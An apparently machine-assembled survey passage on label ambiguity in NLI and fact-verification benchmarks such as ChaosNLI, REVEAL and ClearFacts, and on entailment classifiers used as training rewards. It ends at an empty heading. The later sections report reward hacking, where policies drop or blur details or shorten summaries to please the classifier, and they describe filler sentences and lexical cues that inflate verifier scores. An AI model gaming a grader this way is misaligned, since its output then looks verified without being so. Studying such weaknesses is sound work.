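Pavlick and Kwiatkowski designed a test to tell these situations apart. They took 100 pairs from each of five NLI datasets and showed each pair to 50 people. Each person assumed the first sentence was true and moved a slider to show how likely the second was, from −50 (definitely false) through 0 (could be either) to 50 (definitely true). After removing unreliable raters and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgements each. They rescaled each person's answers because some people use the ends of a slider more often than others.

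For each pair they set aside ten judgements and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which is roughly what careless errors around one true answer would produce. The other was a mixture of bell curves:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

Cluster $k$ has centre $\mu_k$, spread $\sigma_k$ and a share $w_k$ of the answers. The researchers then checked which model gave the ten unseen judgements a higher probability.

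If half the raters put the slider near 45 and half near 0, a single curve will centre on about 22, where hardly anyone answered. A mixture of two curves will predict the unseen judgements better if they split the same way, but not if the two clusters were an accident of who answered first and the unseen judgements fall elsewhere.

Most pairs had a single cluster, so people largely agreed on them. But 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and extra clusters generally improved the prediction of unseen judgements. Some splits were over a single word. Raters disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful, and about whether something must have happened if a person "confesses that" it did. A grader would face the second question whenever a step cites a confession.

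Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when they had more context. They showed raters 300 pairs of related words alone, inside sentences, and with a full paragraph as the first text. The average variance of the rescaled ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one example, people who saw only the words agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, a larger group thought the text ruled out picnicking and a smaller group still thought it left the question open.

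Fatigue could explain part of that increase, since paragraphs are harder to read. But tired raters should give scattered answers rather than separate clusters, and the evidence for separate clusters also rose from words to sentences, though it did not rise significantly further for paragraphs. The researchers call this part of the study exploratory, but it gives little reason to expect fewer disputes about what a text supports when a verifier has a longer source text.

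The test shows that a second cluster will reappear among new raters, but it doesn't show that both clusters are reasonable, since a fifth of people could share a misreading. It also doesn't show that the same person would give the same answer twice. The second round of *VariErr NLI* comes closer to that, because annotators reviewed their own reasons. If annotators no longer defend a label they gave, that is better evidence of an error than the label being unpopular.

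### A hundred labels for each pair

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduces ChaosNLI, a dataset that keeps the usual three labels but has 100 new annotations for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI. Only three of the five original annotators had agreed on each of these pairs. (A further 1,532 items test a different kind of reasoning.) Workers had to pass a test, which about 40% failed. The test used only easy pairs with near-unanimous answers, so it didn't force agreement on hard ones.

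When 100 new annotators labeled each pair, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. In one SNLI pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the claim is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the new ones chose neutral. In another, a person glides at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the claim is that the person is falling to safety with it. The new annotators split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral.

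The headphones label was probably an accident of a small sample. If only 7% of people choose entailment, three or more out of five will do so about 0.3% of the time, which is enough to produce some bad labels in a set of thousands. More annotators would fix that problem but not the one with the parachute, where one person's vote would decide the majority label.

How certain a reader must be also matters. Nie and colleagues told workers to choose entailment if the claim was definitely correct. A reader applying Dagan's standard of "most likely true" could reasonably accept the headphones claim.

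Nie and colleagues also had a separate group of people label 200 pairs from each set, with 100 labels per pair. They measured the distance between the two groups' splits of opinion on a scale from 0, for identical splits, to 1. The distance was about 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI, so the split on a pair is quite stable even when different people label it. However, the two groups' majority labels differed on 14% of the MNLI pairs.

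The NLI models of the time did not reproduce these splits. On SNLI, the best model's predictions were at a distance of 0.22 from people's judgments. On MNLI, no model did better than a baseline that gave each label a probability of one third. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had found the same problem with an earlier model. A developer who sets a verifier's cut-off at a 70% chance of entailment therefore can't assume that at least 70% of readers would accept each step that passes.

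### An audit of 14 fact-verification benchmarks

The pairs in SNLI and MNLI are short, and many come from image captions. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked at material closer to what a step verifier handles. They sampled 14 benchmarks in which the verifier decides whether a document supports a statement. Researchers call this attribution, and it is separate from whether the statement is true. One benchmark, Reveal, consists of steps from model-written reasoning.

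A language model first removed about 42% of the statements as unverifiable or hard to understand on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to. A simple text comparison removed another 3% that copied the document almost word for word. After balancing the labels and removing duplicates, Seo and colleagues had 1,749 items.

They then looked for bad labels as follows:

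1. Four language models judged every item and gave reasons.
2. Items stayed in the search if at least one model disagreed with the human label. This was 40% of them.
3. Three further model judges assessed the dissenting model's reasons for completeness, logic and faithfulness. Only items that satisfied all three went to people, which left 344.
4. Two of the researchers read each item and answered two questions: whether the model's reasoning was correct, and whether anything about it was debatable.

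The original label counted as a mistake if both readers found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable. This happened for 117 of the 1,749 items (6.7%), and another 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The model was clearly wrong in only 68 cases. The readers' answers matched only 52.4% of the time before they took a second look at the disputed items.

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous items by what left the verdict open.

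| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document gives part of a name and the statement gives all of it |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A word or sentence has more than one reading, or is vague |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know that H₂O is water |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document has 1000.3 and the statement has 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

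Many items fit more than one category. In a football story, the verdict depends on whether "Red Devils" and "United" are the same club. A model treated both as names for Manchester United and judged the statement supported. An annotator who doesn't follow football might well have rejected it. The researchers classified this as a knowledge case, then noticed that it is also contextual, because the reader has to work out from the story which United is meant.

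The corrected items became a benchmark called ClearFacts, and the ambiguous ones became a separate set called GrayFacts. Cleaning changed the ranking of nine verifiers by macro F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported statements. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for fact verification, dropped the most.

| Verifier | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Ambiguous items only |
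|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

The last column uses the original labels, and MiniCheck matches them best. Seo and colleagues suggest that scores in that column are so low because the benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently. But the way they chose the items must also lower the scores. GrayFacts includes only items where a general-purpose model had argued convincingly against the label, so other general-purpose models would probably reject the same label.

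The same problem affects the new ranking. If MiniCheck alone disagreed with a wrong label, nobody reviewed the item and MiniCheck was still marked wrong. If one of the four general-purpose models disagreed, a person might correct the label, and similar models would gain. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking to avoid bias, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them. MiniCheck's fall from second to fifth may therefore be partly due to which items people reviewed rather than to better labels.

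People never re-examined the other 1,405 items. The method misses any wrong label that all four models agreed with or that a model rejected with a poor argument. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this and say their preliminary checks found few such cases. They also warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the original benchmarks, which are unfiltered and so should contain a higher share of unclear statements. Seeing a model's argument before giving their own verdict may also have swayed the readers.

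A verifier's instructions greatly affect how many ambiguous items it passes. Without examples, o1 passed about 86% of the GrayFacts statements; with nine worked examples in its instructions, it passed about 60%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 56% and 39%, respectively. These items have no agreed answer, so none of the four rates is wrong, but a policy trained against o1 without examples would have far more loosely supported steps accepted than one trained against Claude with them. Whoever writes the examples therefore has considerable influence over which steps pass.

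### Expert labels that did not survive a second look

One possible solution is to hire people who know the subject. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with doctoral students in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student had published in the area and posed their own research questions. AI research systems answered with long reports, and the students checked selected claims in the reports they felt most confident about.

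The researchers had hidden 143 claims with known answers among the rest, and 120 of these contained a planted error. The students labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, whereas rejecting every one would have scored 84%. At most 23 of their 56 mistakes could have been rejections of sound claims, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors.

In the next round, the students saw an AI system's verdict and reasons for each claim and could revise their own labels. They knew the system might be wrong. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger systems. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much better at settling a dispute than at labelling from scratch.

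The first of these review rounds supports that, except where the student and the system made the same mistake. Students corrected themselves on 22.4% of the hidden claims after seeing a correct verdict, and changed a right answer to match the system's wrong one on only 2.8%. On another 11.2%, both had made the same mistake, and none of those labels changed, because this kind of review depends on somebody disagreeing.

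Huang and colleagues then ran their own verifier on three existing datasets and reviewed the labels it disagreed with.

| Dataset | Disagreements | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 29 of 188 | In 12 cases the evidence in the dataset did not support its label; of the other 17, experts sided with the verifier on 4 and the dataset on 6, and could not settle 7 |
| ExpertQA | 90 of 200 | 14 were not factual claims; in a sample of 30 others, experts sided with the verifier on 28 |
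| Factcheck-Bench | 36 of 200 | The researchers judged 32 to be probable label problems |

The ExpertQA result is striking because the sample contained only answers that the original experts had marked definitely correct or definitely incorrect. The new experts saw neither the original label nor the verifier's verdict, but they could use search engines and language models, so they may have relied on some of the same sources as the verifier.

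SciFact labels the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as supported by an abstract that found no convincing link between common variants of this gene and the disease. But the abstract also reports that carriers of a rare mutation had an estimated 2.26 times the odds of breast cancer, with a margin of error from 0.99 to 5.15. That doesn't prove a link, though it is far from ruling one out. The original annotator seems to have overlooked that the finding of no convincing link applied only to common variants.

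Other disagreements arose because the verifier was answering a different question. SciFact marks as supported the claim that medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) does not raise the risk of serious heart problems in young and middle-aged adults, and the cited study did find no increase. The verifier rejected the claim because newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. The label is defensible as a judgement about what the abstract supports, but out of date as a judgement about the current evidence. The designers of a step grader need to specify which of these judgements it should make.

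Huang and colleagues estimate that their verifier's accuracy on SciFact rises from 84.6% to 94.7% once these problems are taken into account. That estimate is probably too high, because it gives the verifier full credit for all 12 cases where the evidence failed to support the label, and a badly supported label can still be right. It also leaves out any mistakes shared by the verifier and the dataset.

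### Agreement between fact-checking organisations

Professional fact-checkers have more time for each claim and publish their reasons, but Uscinski and Butler (2013) argued in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* that many political statements are still too ambiguous to be rated true or false. They objected to how fact-checkers choose statements and to how they split one statement into several claims or treat several claims as one. They also objected to rating predictions and claims about causes, which the available facts often can't settle.

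In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler had generalised from selected examples. She pointed to high agreement among the main American fact-checking organisations when they examined the same claims.

*Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (Lim, 2018) compared ratings by two fact-checkers, PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two seldom checked the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "half true" or "mostly false".

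Fact-checkers are reasonably consistent about clear cases, as Amazeen held, but less so about the partly true statements that worried Uscinski and Butler. If the cut-off for a reward that only passes or fails a step falls between "half true" and "mostly false", it falls where professional fact-checkers are least consistent.

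## Labelling the steps of open-domain answers: the REVEAL dataset

A verifier can look for a step in a source text only if the step states a fact. Chains of reasoning also contain inferences, such as "so the answer is Texas", which a verifier can't look up in an encyclopedia. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) therefore had annotators check facts and inferences separately.

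To build the REVEAL dataset, the researchers, most of them at Google, prompted three language models to answer questions from four existing datasets in short chains of reasoning. Questions from StrategyQA and MuSiQue require several facts, as in "Would a black widow have use for peaches?" A third dataset asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and the fourth, Fermi, asks for rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Thirteen annotators graded 1,226 answers containing about 4,200 steps in total, usually with five people on each.

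### Four questions about each step

Each sentence of an answer is one step, and the annotators answered up to four questions about it:

1. Is the step relevant to the question?
2. Does it bring in new information, draw an inference, or both?
3. If it brings in information, does a Wikipedia paragraph support it?
4. If it draws an inference, is the inference correct given the earlier steps?

In REVEAL, a step is relevant if it might help answer the question, and an irrelevant step does not make the answer incorrect. Annotators found 98.6% of steps relevant, so this rule hardly affected REVEAL's results. However, a policy trained under this rule could pad its answers with digressions without penalty. *PRO-Step* uses the opposite rule and treats a thought as bad unless it adds something.

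The second question determines how annotators check a step. In one of the paper's examples, a model generates the claims that Taco Bell has thousands of locations and Roy Rogers fewer than 500, followed by the conclusion that more people go in and out of Taco Bell each year. Jacovi and colleagues present this answer as correct. Checking the conclusion as a factual claim would require looking for visitor numbers, but as an inference it passes if the annotator accepts that more restaurants mean more customers.

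Only about 1% of the steps combined a fact and an inference, partly because Jacovi and colleagues prompted the models with worked examples made of short, self-contained sentences. They acknowledge that reasoning in other formats might need an extra stage to separate the claims.

For factual steps, the annotators chose among four labels.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fully attributable | The claim is correct strictly according to the paragraph |
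| Partially attributable | The paragraph supports all the important information but not every detail |
| Contradictory | The paragraph contradicts part of the claim |
| Unsupported | The paragraph contradicts nothing, but some important information lacks support |

The difference between partial support and no support is whether the missing information is important, which the annotator has to decide.

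For each factual step, software retrieved three paragraphs from a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, two by similarity of meaning and one by matching words. Some paragraphs were irrelevant. In a screenshot of the annotation form, a question about the population of Albany, Georgia, comes with two paragraphs about the city, which had 77,434 residents in 2010, and one about a drug called SKF-77,434. Annotators stopped at the first paragraph that fully supported or contradicted the step, and never read more than three. Jacovi and colleagues set this limit to save money and because later paragraphs seldom added support. Annotators judged each paragraph separately, so a claim that needs evidence from two paragraphs might not be found fully supported by either.

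The standard for inferences is not entirely clear. The paper defines a correct inference as one that a reader can logically infer from the previous steps, but annotators were asked whether it is "consistent with the previous steps". The definition requires entailment, while the question could be read as requiring only that the inference not contradict those steps. The answer options do mention a "correct inference", so some annotators may have applied the stricter standard.

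### Texas, California and the separation of facts from logic

Annotators judged inferences as if every stated fact were true. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with an answer to the question of whether California or Texas has the bigger population. Applied to the whole answer, the protocol gives these results:

| Step | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Texas population is 39.53m | Attribution | Fails |
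| 2. California population is 39.24m | Attribution | Passes if a paragraph gives this figure |
| 3. Thus, Texas has a bigger population than California | Logic | Correct |
| 4. So the answer is Texas | Logic | Correct |

The figure for Texas is wrong, and California is the more populous state. But step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, so it passes, and only the step that contains the mistake fails. If the annotators had used the true populations, three steps would have failed because of one wrong number, and training would penalise the policy for two sound inferences.

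Because of this separation, this wrong answer would still score 0.75 if the reward were the share of correct steps. REVEAL's own rule for a whole answer is stricter, and makes the answer incorrect if even one relevant step has a bad inference or lacks full support.

### How far the annotators agreed

The annotators spent five to ten minutes on each step, compared with about 30 seconds under OpenAI's manual, and wrote down a reason for their labels. They still disagreed a good deal. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of annotators:

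$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. Alpha is interpreted like Cohen's kappa. It was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic, so annotators disagreed about half as often as they would have by chance.

The logic figure is easy to misread because most inferences were correct. Suppose each annotator passed 87.5% of them, the share finally labelled "correct". Two annotators would then agree 78% of the time by chance, and an alpha of 0.46 would mean they agreed 88% of the time. But when one rejected an inference, the other would reject it only about half the time, and bad inferences are what a verifier most needs to catch.

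A step counted as undecided if no label received three of the five votes. The researchers moved any answer with at least one undecided step into a separate set, REVEAL-Open, which holds 18% of the answers. They then examined the undecided steps (199 factual steps and 52 inferences) and noted possible causes of each split, sometimes more than one. The table lists the main causes.

| Cause | Factual steps | Inferences | Example |
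|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 25.6% | 15.4% | Whether an animal that has prey is a "predator" |
| Definition of the labels | 23.6% | – | Partial support or none |
| Specialised knowledge | 13.1% | 7.7% | The rules of a sport |
| Unclear reference | 12.6% | 30.8% | "Westworld" could be the film or the TV series |
| Different time frames | 9.5% | 1.9% | The step calls Maradona a soccer player, the source a former one |
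| Calculation or units | – | 42.3% | A conversion that is hard to verify |
| Earlier bad inference | 0.5% | 28.8% | The annotator can't separate the new mistake from the old one |
| Dispute over relevance | – | 23.1% | A step that is borderline or hard to follow |

Jacovi and colleagues think clearer instructions could help, especially on when to use world knowledge and how to tell the attribution labels apart. Clearer instructions would probably raise agreement among annotators, but mostly by moving the decision from them to whoever writes the instructions.

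The three-vote rule also works differently for facts and inferences. If two annotators label a factual step "partially attributable", two "unsupported" and one "contradictory", the step is undecided, even though all five agree that the paragraph doesn't fully support it. For inferences, the form offers only two verdicts, so five votes always settle the step, even when they split three to two. An inference presumably became undecided only when some annotators gave no verdict, for instance because they thought the step was irrelevant or factual. The 18% therefore probably understates how often annotators disagreed about logic.

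### Why "unsupported" does not mean "false"

Only 200 of the 1,002 answers that remained in the main set, REVEAL-Eval, were fully correct. Across all 1,002 answers, 18.5% contained a bad inference and 77.3% had at least one factual step without full support. On their project page, Jacovi and colleagues call these steps attribution errors, but many of them were true.

The researchers looked into this by taking ten unsupported steps from each of the four source datasets and checking whether they were factually correct.

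| Finding | Steps |
|---|---|
| Not factual | 19 |
| True, but the reader needed knowledge or reasoning beyond a relevant paragraph | 13 |
| True, but the evidence was irrelevant | 6 |
| True, but the paragraph supported only one of two claims in the step | 1 |
| True, but the search failed because the step gave only a surname | 1 |

One step was the claim that Deborah Estrin is a member of the Association for Computing Machinery. The evidence supported this only if the reader knew that "ACM" stands for the association. For a step giving the dimensions of a king-size bed, the search found no relevant evidence, although an ordinary Google search found some.

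So 21 of the 40 unsupported steps were true. The sample is small, and the real share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 67%, but even 37% is too high to treat "unsupported" as "false". Like "not enough information" in FEVER, the label depends on the search and the reader as well as the claim.

Jacovi and colleagues attribute roughly half of the unsupported cases to imperfect retrieval. The share seems smaller from their counts, because the evidence was irrelevant in only seven cases, including the one with the surname. In 13 others the paragraph was relevant, and an annotator who knew more or felt free to assume more might have marked the step as supported. A better search could also have found a more explicit paragraph.

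The verdict "not factual" is also somewhat uncertain. In three of the paper's eight examples, the researchers gave it because they could not find evidence for the claim. One of these claims is that the average American yard is 8,000 square feet.

If the sample is representative, about 400 of the roughly 760 unsupported steps in REVEAL-Eval are true. Another 864 steps had full support. A process reward that credited only fully supported steps would then give no credit to nearly a third of the true steps in these two groups.

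### Automatic verifiers in 2024 and 2026

Jacovi and colleagues also tested the automatic verifiers of the time on REVEAL-Eval. The scores below are macro F1.

| Verifier | Attribution | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| T5 entailment model | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 59.4 |

The entailment model, the smallest of the five, was the best at attribution and the worst at logic. Its logic score of 47.3 was barely higher than the roughly 44 a verifier would get by marking every inference correct, since about 80% of the inferences in the test were correct. The researchers conclude that training on simple factual claims does not prepare a model to judge complex inferences.

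The entailment verifier rejected too many sound inferences, while the general language models accepted too many bad ones. GPT-3's F1 was 86.7 for correct inferences but 32.2 for incorrect ones, so training a policy on its grades could have rewarded many conclusions that didn't follow.

Models judged whole answers better when their steps were judged separately. PaLM-2-L scored 61.9 when it gave one verdict on an entire answer, and 76.4 when the researchers combined its verdicts on the individual steps. GPT-3's score rose from 35.6 to 71.9.

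Newer models do better on attribution. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports macro F1 scores on REVEAL of 93.7 for GPT-5, 93.2 for GPT-4.1 and 92.2 for o3. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the six systems with the highest averages on a public fact-checking leaderboard in November 2026, which scored between 88.6 and 91.6 on 1,710 claims from REVEAL. The leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which consults three models, scored 90.6, while one of those models scored 90.8 by itself.

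Leaderboard scores have improved only modestly since *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced the benchmark and reported a score of about 87 for GPT-4 on the same REVEAL claims. The labels may be part of the reason. Seo and colleagues audited 100 REVEAL items and judged 10 ambiguous, even though the undecided answers had already been removed.

These recent scores cover only attribution. *MiniCheck* dropped REVEAL's logic labels and counted any claim without full support as unsupported, which put 77% of the claims in that category. Merging the labels removes the dispute over partial support, but a claim with one minor unsupported detail now gets the same grade as one the paragraph contradicts. The leaderboard also doesn't show whether newer verifiers can recognise a bad inference, which was the main weakness in 2024.

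### Leaving out the undecided answers

Jacovi and colleagues evaluated verifiers only on REVEAL-Eval, and there is a good case for doing so. If five trained annotators cannot reach a majority, there is no agreed answer to score a verifier against. Choosing a label anyway favours verifiers whose judgements resemble those of the person who chose it. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B came last of nine verifiers on the cleaned items but beat the much stronger o1 on the ambiguous ones.

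However, excluding every answer that contains an undecided step also removes roughly 600 steps that were not undecided. Only about 250 steps, or 6% of the total, were undecided, but they led to the exclusion of 18% of the answers. Longer answers are more likely to be excluded because they have more chances to contain an undecided step.

As with ProcessBench, the remaining examples are also easier than those a verifier will have to judge in training, which include loose approximations, claims about changing facts and steps that rely on common knowledge. Testing on these easier examples can lead developers to choose the wrong verifier. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that, on tasks where many items have more than one correct rating, the judge selected by commonly used validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed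 for several correct ratings.

Other papers chose what to include differently. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) removed 3% to 14% of the questions in three datasets because a language model, rather than people who disagreed, could not find a complete path of supported facts to the answer. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) did nearly the reverse, building its test from reasoning on which model judges disagreed, with people deciding the labels.

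REVEAL's undecided answers are still available, with all five annotators' labels and reasons. A developer can therefore measure a verifier's accuracy on the settled steps and, separately, the share of undecided steps it passes. That share has no correct value, but it shows how much disputed reasoning the verifier would reward.

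## Training models on an entailment verdict

A developer can also use an entailment model's verdict as a reward during training, so that the policy learns to write text that raises the model's probability of entailment. The policy also learns from any blind spot in the entailment model and any standard it applies that many readers would reject.

### The summarisation experiment

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained models to summarise BBC news articles in one sentence. In the dataset they used, each article's opening sentence is the reference summary and the rest is the text to summarise. Opening sentences often contain facts that the article doesn't repeat, and an earlier study had found that only 20% of these references followed from the remaining text. A model that imitates the references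 therefore learns to add unsupported details.

The researchers started from such a model and trained it further with reinforcement learning. An entailment classifier read the article $x$ and the finished summary $y$, so the whole summary was a single step. Adding up the reward over the words of the summary gives

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,\log p(\text{entailed} \mid x, y) + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

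The first term is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that the article entails the summary. Because of the logarithm, this term can rise most for summaries with a low probability. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.5 adds about 1.6, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only about 0.1. The second term compares the summary's probability under the starting model, $\pi_{\text{start}}$, with its probability under the current policy, $\pi$. It penalises the policy for drifting towards text that the starting model would rarely write, such as a bland sentence that fits any article. The developer sets the balance between the two terms with $\alpha$.

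The table shows results for the largest policy, which had 11 billion parameters. Three people judged each of 100 summaries and were told to answer "no" if the summary deviated even slightly from the article.

| Measure | Starting model | Heavier drift penalty (α = 0.2) | Lighter drift penalty (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
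| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Tokens that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

The lightly penalised model really improved. Its human score roughly doubled, which would not have happened if it had mainly learned to fool the classifier. People also found its summaries more concise and better at covering the main points. It reused more of the article's words, but mostly one at a time rather than in long copied passages.

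The classifier's scores still overstated the result. Part of the 38-point gap between the classifier's 94.7% and the raters' 56.6% comes from the raters' stricter standard, since the two measures were already 37 points apart before training. Both rose by about 30 points, but training removed 85% of the unsupported summaries by the classifier's count and only 40% by the raters' count.

The remaining errors were also harder for the classifier to detect. If the 100 summaries are representative, then before training it must have passed at least half of the summaries people rejected, and after training at least 88%. Training removed the errors the classifier could detect and left the others, so the classifier was fairly useful at the start but provided little further training signal by the end.

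The raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries by majority vote. Of these, 28 contained a small addition, usually a name, number, place or role, and the classifier had passed most of those 28. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish Ambassador, which is roughly right, but a reader couldn't have inferred it from the article, which never gave his job. Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on background knowledge about the world.

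### Saying less to score more

To see what the policy had learned, the researchers examined 60 summaries from the more heavily penalised version. The verdict on each had changed during training, mostly from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader, for example by changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts.

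Leaving out doubtful details is often good practice in a one-sentence summary, but in a chain of reasoning, a later step may need them. For example, "States set their own voting ages" is a safer claim than "Georgia's voting age was 18", but it isn't enough to determine whether a Georgian could vote in 1968.

A much smaller policy, with 220 million parameters, wrote summaries that were too short, at half the length of the references. Its entailment score rose, which the researchers describe as reward hacking. They suggest that larger models are less prone to this partly because the larger starting model gives such short summaries a lower probability, which increases the penalty for drifting from it.

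Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) had already found, in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, that very short sentences got misleadingly high entailment scores. They therefore multiplied the score by the length of the summary divided by the length of the reference. This fix needs a reference of suitable length, which a reasoning task may not have.

### Cues in the claim and overlapping words

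Some blind spots of entailment models come from the claims that paid workers wrote for SNLI and MNLI, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the claims alone, without the texts. It labeled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI correctly. Always giving the most common label would score about 35%.

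Workers wrote claims with patterns that revealed the label. For a text about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradictory claim was that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Negation is common in contradictions, so a classifier can learn to associate "not" with that label whatever the text says. Neutral claims often add a purpose, such as that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family. Entailed claims tend to be short and general.

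Gururangan and colleagues trace some of these habits to the single example in the SNLI instructions. The example describes two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors" in the entailed claim and adds "to catch a stick" in the neutral one. Whoever wrote it probably influenced thousands of labels without meaning to.

Entailment models also rely on shared words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS from pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The words are nearly the same, but the roles are reversed. Four models trained on MNLI mostly scored below 10% on pairs where the overlap was misleading, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, the strongest of them, got every pair wrong when the subject and object of an active sentence were swapped.

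MNLI's training set has few examples that could teach models that a claim built from a text's own words may not follow from the text. It has only 261 pairs in which such a claim doesn't follow, compared with 2,158 in which it does.

### Whether newer models still have these faults

In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but still only 9.5% on the HANS items with misleading word overlap. Training designed to counter such shortcuts raised the HANS score on those items to 54.3%, which is about chance, and the result varied widely between runs.

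The best recent evidence on general language models concerns cues in the claim. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from the test items and measured how much of each model's above-chance performance remained. Systems that answer directly kept 36% to 72% of it on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset of claims people wrote to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept similar shares on both, 43% and 38%.

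The models might have memorised MNLI, so the researchers also had two other language models write new items about material published after 1 September 2026, and people checked the labels. When the researchers deleted the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style than on items written to avoid the known cues. When they instead deleted the small words that carry those cues, such as "not", the models kept more of their performance on the items written to avoid the cues.

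So the newer models can still use the cues. This doesn't show how much they rely on them when the nouns are present, since a model will use whatever remains once the nouns are removed. The eight models also include none of the strongest from late 2026.

Using a language model to write the training data doesn't remove the cues either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI claims alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on items written by GPT-4. According to *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025), language models are more likely to predict entailment when the claim uses more common words than the text, and training them on entailment data strengthens this tendency. General words tend to be common, so this could further reward vague claims.

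### From a flawed classifier to a flawed policy

All this evidence about cues and overlap concerns classifiers. A policy trained on their verdicts might learn to exploit the same faults, depending on whether bad text scores higher than good text or only as high.

If a verifier accepts both "The actor paid the doctor" and "The doctor paid the actor" with equal confidence, training won't teach the policy to swap the roles, but it won't correct a swap either. A verifier that is biased against negation is more harmful. It may give a low score to "Georgia did not require voters to be 21", which was true in 1968, and the policy would then learn to avoid saying so.

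Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that adding a stock sentence with no content to a summary raised its score from several verifiers, often by more than the gap between a less and a more factual summariser. MiniCheck also tended to lower its score when a rewording kept the meaning but added a negation. Scores from GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, were much harder to inflate, but the model sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the researchers altered the source to contradict well-known facts, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the equivalent mistake with unaltered sources.

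Ramprasad and Wallace edited the text themselves rather than training a policy to find these tricks. A policy discovers a trick only if it happens to produce it while sampling, and a drift penalty makes odd text less likely. In the experiment by Roit and colleagues, the policies demonstrably learned to write shorter and vaguer summaries, and most of the errors people found were added details. Their classifier had trained on ANLI, which probably helped. But ANLI does contain cues. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the dataset, a model that saw only the claims scored between 41.5% and 51.0% on ANLI's three rounds, where random guessing would score about 33%.

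### GRACE: a reward for each supported step

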